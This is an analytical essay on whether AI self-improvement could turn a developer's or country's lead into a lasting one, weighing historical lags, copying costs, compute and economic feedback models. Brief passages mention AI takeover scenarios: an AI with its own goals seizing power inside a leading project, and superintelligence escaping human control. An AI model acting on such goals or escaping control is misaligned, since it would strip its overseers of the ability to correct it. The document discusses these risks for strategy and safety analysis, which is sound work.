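# Whether compounding self-improvement would make an AI lead unlike past technological leads

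## How earlier technological leads ended

A technological lead is the time during which one country or company can do something its rivals cannot yet do. The United States held such a lead in nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested an atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The American bombs did not help design better ones. Physicists and engineers did that work, and the Soviet Union had them too.

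Artificial intelligence (AI) may turn out differently, because improving an AI system is intellectual work that consists of writing code, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. An AI system that could do most of this work would help build its own successor, and its owner's lead might then grow, whereas earlier leads shrank. Economists, strategists and AI researchers disagree about how likely this is, and sceptics usually start from the historical record.

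### Time lags and capability gaps

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable technology of a given kind, and followers are those behind it. A follower's distance from the leader can be measured as a time lag or a capability gap. The time lag is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is than the follower's at the same moment.

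Two cars on one road show how a lead can shrink in time while growing in distance. In town, both cars drive at 10 metres a second, and the second car is five seconds, or 50 metres, behind the first. On the motorway, both drive at 30 metres a second, and the second car is four seconds, or 120 metres, behind. The distance has more than doubled even though the time lag has fallen, because distance is the lag multiplied by the speed. Roughly the same holds for technology: when the whole field moves faster, each month of lag means a larger gap in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pact between rival powers to pause AI development, makes the same distinction between a "capability gap" and a "calendar lag".

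For past technologies only the time lag is easy to state, since ships and satellites share no scale of capability.

| Technology and milestone | Leader | Follower | Time lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test of a two-stage design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 |
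| Satellite, first launch into orbit | Soviet Union, early October 1957 | United States, end of January 1958 | 4 |
| Dreadnought-type battleship, entry into service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |

The length of a lead depends a good deal on the milestone used to measure it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. Counting that device as a hydrogen bomb shortens the lag from 36 months to nine. For the battleships, using the launch of the hull as the milestone gives a lag of about 25 months.

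The *Dreadnought* also shows how a new technology can wipe out its owner's older advantage. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships typically carried four, and it was a few knots faster. That margin is surely too small to support Kokotajlo's (2019) suggestion, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one ship of each new type in this period could have beaten all the older ships together. But it was enough to devalue the older battleships, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else, so Germany could start the next round of building much closer to level.

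### How followers caught up

Followers caught up in several ways, often using more than one at once. Some made the same discoveries independently. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, and American academics with no access to that work rediscovered them within a few years.

Earlier technological leads ended when rivals imitated what they could see. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, give Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* as an example, but their thesis is that growing complexity has since made imitation much harder.

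Informants inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union still needed four more years, so the stolen knowledge shortened the work but left much of it to do.

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo says from memory that spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials.

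Diminishing returns can also shrink a lead, even if nobody steals or copies anything. Once a leader has made the easy improvements, each further one takes more effort, while the follower still has easy ones left to make. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether an early lead in AI would limit itself in such ways or reinforce itself. In a short essay of the same title, he writes that commanding leads have always eroded, and he attributes the loss of Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns.

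### Bostrom's argument from past races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used cases like these in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to dictate the future. He called this position a decisive strategic advantage. Under his definition, quoted by Mateusz in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a project has such an advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination", which requires much more than being ahead.

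Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies: fission bombs, fusion bombs, satellites, crewed spaceflight, intercontinental missiles, and missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. He put the lag between the leader and its nearest rival at one to 60 months. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, summarizes these lags as a few months to a few years.

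Bostrom then compared those lags with the length of what he calls the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, it is shorter than a typical lag, so the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, a typical lag is short by comparison and several projects go through the takeoff together. A takeoff of about a year could go either way. In Bostrom's example of that case, the leader starts six months before the follower. After nine months it reaches what he calls the crossover, when the AI system itself does most of the work of improving it, and in month 12 it reaches strong superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people. The follower reaches the crossover only in month 15.

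The time lag in this example stays at six months throughout. The leader gains its advantage because ability grows slowly at first and then quickly, so a six-month lag amounts to a huge difference in ability when the leader finishes. Only the six-month figure comes from history, and Bostrom has to argue separately for this pattern of growth. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing useful by watching the leader. Bostrom does discuss imitation, which he describes as a headwind for the leader, but he adds that a follower who drops too far behind might no longer be able to absorb the leader's advances.

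His most interesting case is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when he thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to build one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured using or threatening force before the Soviet Union could get nuclear weapons. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused.

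Others doubt that the United States ever had that advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues against Bostrom that the American nuclear lead was too small to give a dominant position, and that even a large enough lead must last long enough to take effect. A commenter on Grace's summary added that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but the monopoly lasted 49 months and ended without American domination, which is at least a reason not to assume that a lead brings domination. Mateusz makes a related point about the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents by every usual measure but failed to impose the government it wanted.

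Kokotajlo guesses that in the industrial age a state would have needed a lead of about thirty years to defeat the rest of the world. He thinks that on several occasions the strongest state of the day could have beaten the entire world of three decades earlier, and he imagines the Germany of 1939 appearing in 1910. No great power came close to being thirty years ahead of the others. But if technology moved ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months, and lags of that size are ordinary, as the table shows. This conclusion depends on lags staying about as long as they used to be while everything else sped up. Kokotajlo says that he is no historian, and in the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay he has added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake". The argument is more useful as an illustration of how lag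 and speed combine than as a forecast.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters make the much stronger claim that whoever first builds superintelligence, even with a small lead, could gain an advantage that nobody could overcome. A state that managed this could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). None of the four leads in the table produced such an advantage, so the claim has to depend on something peculiar to AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI needs to explain why AI is unusual.

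### A product that does the research

The usual account of why an AI lead might differ from earlier ones is that AI could do the research. In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI does much of the work of producing a better one.

Better AI comes partly from compute, meaning the chips, and the calculations they perform, that developers use to train AI, run it and experiment on it. More compute takes money, factories and electricity, and as Gan notes, every chip that serves customers is one that researchers cannot use. Better AI also comes from software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that improve AI on the same compute. An AI system that finds a better training method can use it without waiting for anyone to build a factory,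 so a fast self-improvement loop would most likely run through software.

The proposed difference from the bomb is that a better AI researcher would speed up the research that leads to the next one, whereas a better bomb did not speed up weapons research. AI systems could also supply more research labour than people can because, as Mateusz notes, developers can run many copies of one system and the copies can think much faster than humans.

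Gan's model illustrates how acceleration would affect a lead. It scores capability from 0, where AI has automated the engineering side of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as at the bottom on the same compute. The climb takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. If a follower speeds up on reaching the same stages and so stays exactly six months behind, Gan's growth law gives a capability gap of about 0.06 when the leader starts the climb and about 0.7 when the leader finishes, a twelvefold increase. Gan presents the model's inputs as assumptions for a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

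Some earlier tools also helped to make their successors. The accuracy of a screw-cutting lathe depends on the long screw that guides its cutting tool, and a good lathe can cut a good guide screw for the next lathe. Engineers now lay out and check each new computer chip with software that runs on earlier chips, because nobody could place billions of transistors by hand.

Britain's lead in machinery and America's lead in semiconductors, Sytsma's two examples of eroded leads, were both in tools that help their makers build better ones. Rivals caught up anyway, which is evidence against the idea that any such feedback is enough to keep a leader in front.

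How far the precedent applies to AI depends on how much of the work the tool does. A lathe did the cutting, while a machinist decided what to make and noticed mistakes. If a tool does half of a job instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, the job goes at most twice as fast. AI that did all of AI research would remove that limit, though experiments would still need compute. Access also matters. Makers of lathes and chip-design software sold them abroad, so followers had the same tools. An AI developer could likewise sell access to its best system, or it could keep the system for its own researchers.

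## The case that a self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals

The idea of a machine that takes over its own improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

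Good's argument is about people and machines, and doesn't consider competitors. The machine's first owner would pull away from rivals only if the intelligence explosion happened too fast for anyone else to join in.

In 2008, in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one project's AI might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, before other projects could react. Natural selection produced human brains, which produced science, but scientists cannot use science to rebuild their own brains. In his view, an AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

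Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Self-improvement would likewise fade or run away, depending on whether each improvement led to less or more than one further improvement of similar size. Steady growth would need returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

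He also doubted that rival projects could trade improvements, since he expected their AI systems to have quite different designs. That expectation now looks wrong. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that all current models used the same basic design, the Transformer, so a method that works for one company has a good chance of working for another.

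### The premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Research is the bottleneck on AI progress, so more or better research would make AI improve faster.
2. AI can do that research.
3. Better AI does more of the research and does it better, so each improvement helps to bring about the next.
4. The first developer to reach this stage keeps most of the benefit, because its rivals can neither copy its advances quickly nor match its speed.

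If all four are true, the first developer to cross the threshold is ahead of its rivals and also advancing faster than any of them.

The evidence that research limits progress is that developers find ways to get more out of the same chips. Amodei calls these gains compute multipliers. A multiplier of two cuts the cost of training a model from $10 million to $5 million. He reports that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. More researchers ought to find them sooner.

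But researchers need chips to test their ideas. Amodei adds that American companies and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have many more chips than their best-known models needed and use the extra ones partly for research. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing the most advanced models. Critics who expect a shortage of compute to hold back the leader dispute the premise that research is the bottleneck, or at least that research is more thinking than experimenting.

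Good defined his machine as better than people at everything intellectual, so he could assume that it could do AI research. The modern argument needs only AI that is good at AI research, which people can test for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes one small test in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. From that single request it trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements it tried out and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. Conitzer takes this as evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps automatically, but says it does not establish that AI can produce radically new ideas. Sceptics who think AI lacks a good researcher's judgement dispute this second premise, that AI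 can do the research, as do those who find little measured acceleration in AI research.

Even if AI did all the research, each generation might gain less than the one before, as in a chain reaction where each split atom splits, on average, slightly fewer than one other. Critics who expect diminishing returns or a ceiling on software progress dispute the third premise, that better AI keeps the loop going.

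Most of the remaining objections concern whether the leader keeps the benefit. Rivals can copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. They can also hire the leader's staff, read its publications, steal its files or automate their own research with models that anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (late 2026) estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, so following may already halve their lag. The estimate does not show how well following would work against a leader that kept its best systems to itself.

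### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that progress will be gradual and spread among many projects, so no single one will get far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted most of this in 2019 and assumed, as Christiano expected, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, if it chose to, at 30% or more. He thought this would have taken a thirty-year lead in the industrial age. A lead of fixed length covers more change when change is fast, so the lead needed would shrink to between four months and three years.

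Critics had told Kokotajlo that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get that far ahead. He answered with a simple model in which every project makes discoveries and decides which to publish and which to keep secret. Each project can use everything public plus its own secrets, so the one with the most secrets has the most knowledge, even though the others together discover far more.

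Suppose, for illustration, that the whole field publishes 100 discoveries a month, while the leader keeps 12 secret and the follower keeps 10. After a year both know the same 1,200 public discoveries, and the leader has 144 secrets to the follower's 120. The gap has grown from two discoveries after the first month to 24, even though the leader never came close to outproducing the world. But the leader's knowledge grows by 112 discoveries a month, so the follower is only about a week behind. If nobody published anything and both kept the same number of secrets, the lag would be two months. Secret research does widen the gap, but it produces a long lead only when it makes up a large share of all progress.

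This version leaves out self-improvement. Kokotajlo notes that a project's rate of discovery should rise with the knowledge it already has, and he expects the gap to grow much faster once this effect is included.

The leader also has to keep its research secret. Kokotajlo argued that even if research sped up a hundredfold, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. A project might therefore go three years, or four months, without losing many of its secrets, though he was not particularly confident about this. He also thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support the leader for about five years, so it would not have to sell its best technology too early.

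Rival countries or companies might pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. Even a successful coalition would count as another project, which could then gain the decisive advantage itself.

In the scenario he considered plausible, the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner is a year ahead of the next company. Leaks, sales and spying cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range seems inconsistent with his starting assumption, since at ten to a hundred times the old speed, six months would bring five to fifty years of progress. Reaching his thirty-year threshold would take a speed-up of at least sixty times, so the lower part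 of Christiano's range would not be enough.

He did not predict that a company or government would use such an advantage to rule the world. He was more worried that an AI with its own goals might seize power from inside the leading project. A project that kept control of its AI might use its position for something narrower, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

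### Amodei on the American lead

In January 2025, DeepSeek had just released models that came close, in some respects, to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued that this did not undermine American controls on chip exports to China. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. Both countries would have such AI if China could get that many chips, but otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. Amodei said it was unclear whether this lead would last, but he saw "at least the possibility" that it could become a "durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

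Amodei's claim is more cautious than Yudkowsky's. In his account, a shortage of chips puts the follower behind, and self-improvement might then keep it there. He did not claim that self-improvement alone would separate two rivals with similar numbers of chips. He also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, though he denied that export controls were a way to avoid competition.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. By September 2026, he saw this as a danger because AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and he proposed that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models.

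In passages that Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, quotes from the essay, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. If they slowed down more than that, he says, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give developers "breathing room". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

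In 2026 Amodei wanted to restrain self-improvement, which fits awkwardly with his 2025 view that it might make an American lead last. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, criticises the September essay for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead through chip controls, action against distillation and tighter security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If American companies obeyed such limits and Chinese ones did not, self-improvement would help the Chinese companies, and the American lead would have to rest on chips and secrecy.

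Amodei also describes self-improvement as starting "across the industry", at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Several American companies may then cross the threshold at about the same time, and it isn't obvious from the argument how any of them would pull away from the others.

### The dominance doctrine

Other writers make bolder claims. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Alex Amadori and three colleagues reconstruct the dominance doctrine from its supporters' statements, without defending it. They also describe an extinction doctrine, in which people lose control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order.

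In their account, the doctrine begins with AI systems that can do most or all AI research. Human ability then no longer limits progress. Compute and energy might, but AI could loosen those limits too, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. From that point any gap between the leader and the others could only grow, and at an increasing rate, so supporters think a small lead would be enough. Amadori and colleagues cite an Anthropic pitch to investors that similarly predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

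Superintelligence would also produce new weapons, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. The leader could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, making its position permanent.

Some people who hold this view, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, hope that a group of democracies will get so far ahead that its rivals accept a deal. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. He adds that every month of lead would also matter for safety, because developers in a close race would feel forced to drop their precautions.

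The doctrine depends on the owners of a superintelligent AI being able to control it. Good set a similar condition for his "last invention", which had to be docile. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI would improve, but they doubt that anyone could control it, so they think the first developer would gain nothing.

### Longer lags, wider gaps and power over rivals

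The argument that a self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals can lead to three different conclusions, which people often treat as one. The follower's time lag could get longer, the capability gap could get wider, or the leader could gain the power to stop its rivals.

Of these, the wider capability gap is the easiest to produce, because any speed-up that reaches the leader first will do it. In Gan's model, for example, the gap grows twelvefold even though the follower stays exactly six months behind.

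The time lag grows only if the follower goes through the same stages more slowly than the leader did. Suppose the leader gains four points a month on some scale of ability once AI takes over its research. A follower with fewer chips reaches that stage six months later and then gains only two points a month. It needs a year to cover what the leader covered in six months, so it ends up twelve months behind. For this to happen, something besides the leader's head start in self-improvement has to hold the follower back, such as Amodei's export controls. Copying has the opposite effect, because a follower that learns from the leader can go through the same stages faster than the leader did.

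The doctrine's claim that any gap could only grow is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the gap in capability can keep growing while the follower stays only a few months behind. To call the lead insurmountable, the doctrine's proponents must show either that the time lag grows too or that the leader can use the wide gap before the follower reaches the same level.

Power over rivals depends on more than AI. Mateusz treats the claim that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a separate premise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei moves too quickly from a Chinese lead in models to Chinese military domination. Even with a better model, producing drones requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and organising military units. Bauschard says that an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other,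 for example when one country can attack another's infrastructure and the other can neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

Conitzer quotes a 2026 post in which Anthropic staff similarly concede that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industrial production works. Believers in the dominance doctrine can reply that superintelligence would automate the factories too. That may be right, but automating them would take time, and rivals could act in the meantime. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

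## The case that rivals would catch up as they did before

People who expect rivals to keep up with a self-improving AI first point out that followers in every field have an advantage, because they only have to reproduce something they know can be done instead of finding out what works.

### What copying costs

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first attempt to measure the copier's advantage. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products, and compared what each had cost its inventor with the cost of a legal copy. Mansfield reported in *R&D and Innovation* (1984) that copying cost about 65 per cent as much as inventing, on average, and took about 70 per cent as long. These figures cover everything from research to the start of marketing, including prototypes, building the plant and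 getting round any patent.

Copying costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 per cent of what the original had cost or more than 90 per cent. Mansfield adds in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper. Long experience with similar products had often given the inventor know-how that patents did not reveal and outsiders could not easily get. The sample is also small, at 48 products, and nobody had yet copied 14 of them, so for those the researchers relied on the inventors' own estimates.

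Patents did little to slow copiers. Rivals copied about 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms thought that a patent typically added 11 per cent to the cost of copying, or about 30 per cent for drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the inventor would have had to disclose a secret.

So it matters how long secrets last. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

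Suppose a product takes three years to go from that decision to the market. A rival that hears of the decision after 12 months, and needs 70 per cent as long to bring out its own version, will take another 25 months and start selling one month after the leader. If it hears after 18 months, it will start selling seven months after the leader. This calculation combines averages from two studies and assumes that the rival starts work as soon as it hears, so many real lags must have been longer.

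*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which uses citations to follow ideas between organisations, reports longer lags. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since a citation appears only after somebody has published work that builds on the idea.

A lead can be worth having even if rivals soon close it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) report that aircraft and semiconductor firms secured their returns mainly through lead time and the learning curve, the fall in production costs that comes with experience. The firms Mansfield studied likewise kept introducing products that others could copy for two-thirds of the original cost, mostly because they expected to profit before the copies arrived.

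### Hanson's argument that progress has many sources

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 exchange, thought that the way discoveries happen also favours followers. In his view, progress comes mostly from many small improvements by different people in different places, and rarely from one deep insight. Useful improvements spread as people buy, copy and adapt them. Any single project makes only a small part of what it uses, so a project that learned to improve itself would still be adding to a much larger stock of work that others were also adding to.

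Mansfield notes that the German chemist Karl Ziegler and the Italian Giulio Natta contributed to the productivity of the American chemical industry, though neither worked for it. He also found that technology was crossing borders faster than before. Of the technologies that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in other developed countries between 1969 and 1978, about 75 per cent were less than five years old, compared with about 27 per cent in the 1960s. The firms chose to make these transfers, so the figures are little evidence about theft or leaks. But they are evidence against assuming that technology spreads at a constant speed while everything else accelerates.

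Yudkowsky's doubt that rival projects could share improvements has not held up well, since the projects settled on the same basic design. A harder question for Hanson is whether progress would still be dispersed if it didn't depend on people in many places. Improvements have come from many places partly because skilled people work in many places, but a developer that could run a million copies of a good AI researcher would have something like its own crowd of researchers. Those copies would share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they might be a poor substitute for a million different people. Still, Hanson's account is of research done by people, and nobody knows how much of it would apply to research done by AI.

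### Christiano's objections to hoarding

Kokotajlo's 2019 model avoided part of Hanson's objection because its leading project could use both its own secrets and everything others published.

Christiano objected that projects use one another's private technology, which they pay for, as well as what others publish. A company that sells its technology earns money to develop more. A company that hoards its technology has less income than its competitors and, over time, less technology as well. If the hoarding company's technology really were so much better than everybody else's, Christiano argued, the company could have come to dominate simply by selling products.

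He thought this would be true even in a world without secrets, since every project needs machinery and other physical capital from outside. AI projects in 2019 could ignore the rest of the economy because they made little of value to it. Once they made something really valuable, he expected projects that traded to be "radically faster" than those that used their inventions only in-house.

Kokotajlo cited DeepMind as evidence that a project can do without much income. The AI laboratory, owned by Google's parent company, had never made a profit and was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Armies routinely hoard technology. Another commenter pointed out that a company can also earn money without giving away its secrets, as Google does by letting people use its search engine while keeping the algorithms private.

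But Kokotajlo conceded that if AI makes the economy grow very fast, the investors who can afford the leading project this year will be "paupers" beside those who can afford to fund AI research the next year. If a hoarding project relied on the first group's money, its share of the world's resources would shrink, and so would its lead.

Christiano also thought AI progress depended less on the few gifted people Kokotajlo emphasised than on compute, energy, data and ordinary software. On that view, a coalition against the leader would need no special organisation, because it would look much like the existing world economy, in which firms that have never met supply each other through trade.

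Christiano was much more willing to accept that a major state might pull ahead. He agreed that a great power could gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. A company is different because it starts out tiny. Another commenter calculated that a project spending a billion dollars a year made up about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. AI companies have grown a great deal since then, so they would need fewer doublings.

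Kokotajlo replied that income is a bad measure of power, since Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés relied heavily on the resources of many thousands of local allies, which weakens the example.

Kokotajlo raised another advantage that states have over companies. A government can tax a booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, so the project's budget grows with the economy even though the project sells nothing. This is probably the best answer to Christiano's point about money, though it works only for states.

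### What remains of Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo never published the improved version he planned because, while writing it, he realised that the original contained the "big mistake" he later flagged. It certainly doesn't follow that slow leaks would mean long lags, because rivals also catch up by making the same discoveries themselves, and they would make them faster as the rest of research sped up.

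Suppose a secret takes 12 months to leak, and rivals would need 30 months to discover it on their own. The leader keeps its advantage for 12 months. If everyone's research goes ten times as fast while leaks stay as slow as before, rivals make the discovery themselves in three months, so the lag falls from 12 months to three.

Part of the argument survives, because slow leaks do help the leader. Three months at the new speed bring as much progress as 30 months at the old one, so the capability gap has grown from 12 months' worth of old progress to 30. But the gap stops growing there, however fast research becomes, because rivals now close it by rediscovering the leader's advances themselves. A 30-month gap is also far short of Kokotajlo's threshold of thirty years. To get further ahead, the leader has to speed up its research by more than its rivals do, and keeping individual discoveries secret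 cannot achieve that.

### Whether AI also makes following cheaper

Sceptics doubt that AI would speed up the leader's research much more than everyone else's. Copying a method also takes research, since people have to write code, run experiments and work out why their version performs worse than the original. AI that does this work for the leader could do it for a follower too. Followers might rent the leader's system, train their own models on its outputs, or use models that anyone can download.

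Suppose the leader takes ten months to produce each generation of AI and a follower takes seven months to copy one, in line with Mansfield's average, so the follower keeps up comfortably. If AI then cuts the leader's time to five months and does nothing for the follower, the follower falls two months further behind with every generation. If AI also halves the follower's time, to three and a half months, the follower keeps up as easily as before. Sceptics can therefore accept that AI will accelerate research, as long as followers get a similar acceleration.

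One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument thought that a team that stole the leader's code might not learn to use it as skilfully as the leader in the few months available. Another replied that learning how stolen code works should speed up along with everything else, since AI could automate much of the testing, though engineers might still need time to develop an intuition for an unfamiliar design. Mansfield found that know-how kept copying as expensive as inventing for one product in seven. That might become more common if a leader's know-how were mostly in an AI system that only its own staff could use.

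A leader might therefore keep its best system to itself. Christiano objected that hoarding costs too much. That is true of most products, since a drug that nobody can buy earns nothing and cures nobody. But the owner of an AI that can do research can use it to build the next AI. Selling access also has an unusual drawback, because a rival that rents the system gets research labour even if it never learns how the system works.

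Whether a developer gains more by using all its chips for research or by using some to serve customers depends on how soon the research produces results. Two developers, A and B, might start with 100 chips each. A uses all its chips for research, and its investors cover its running costs but buy no more chips. B uses half its chips to serve customers and earns enough to increase its number of chips by 50 per cent a year. In the first year, A uses 100 chips for research and B uses 50. B uses 75 in the second year and about 112 in the third, overtaking A's 100. By the end of the fourth year, B has done slightly more research in total.

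Hoarding could be the better strategy if automated research brought a very large gain within two or three years. Self-improvement would help the hoarder, since its early research would make its later research more productive. Selling would be better if the gain took longer or if progress depended mainly on having more chips. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about these quantities, but neither gave measurements of them in their comments.

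A developer can also sell an older system and keep the newest for its own researchers. It then has both income and a head start, while its rivals can rent research labour that is a few months out of date. In the example with generations of AI, the leader takes five months per generation and an unaided follower takes seven. If the older system made the follower's copying 1.4 times as fast, the follower would stop falling further behind.

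## The case that a lead would last through money and machines

Some analysts expect a lead in AI to last even if followers match the leader's models, because the followers might still have far fewer machines to run them on. The country with more compute could run more AI, earn more from it, and spend the income on still more compute.

Lennart Heim made the first part of this argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, when he led the compute team at a RAND policy centre. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and thought people would read too much into this. American companies used only a fraction of their chips to train their best models, so a country with fewer chips could still train a competitive one. He compared such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a flagship product but not in large numbers.

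He suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees". A country can employ only as many as its chips can run, and Heim put American compute at roughly ten times China's. If both countries had the same model and China could run a million copies, the United States could run ten million, putting them to work in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research.

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet the American lead in model performance was under three percentage points, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. Private investment excludes government money, so the real difference in spending is probably smaller.

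But a tenfold advantage in compute could stay tenfold, or shrink if China built data centres faster. Heim says the advantage compounds as AI raises productivity, but he does not work out how quickly, or what would stop a rival from catching up. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this process.

### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through its own effects until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

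His model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any job a person can. It tracks a capability gap, a deployment gap (how much more AI the leader puts to work in its economy) and a hardware gap (how many more chips, data centres and power supplies it has for running AI). The capability and deployment gaps, together with ordinary capital such as factories, determine the income gap.

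Sytsma measures the gaps on a logarithmic scale, where zero means parity. Leaving aside the leader's temporary head start, they change each year roughly as follows:

- Change in capability gap = a × capability gap + b × deployment gap
- Change in deployment gap = c × capability gap − d × deployment gap
- Change in hardware gap = m × income gap − e × hardware gap

Here b is how much a bloc learns from using AI, c is how far better AI leads to wider use, and m is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. The follower catches up in deployment at rate d and in hardware at rate e. Another term slows the leader down if it tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

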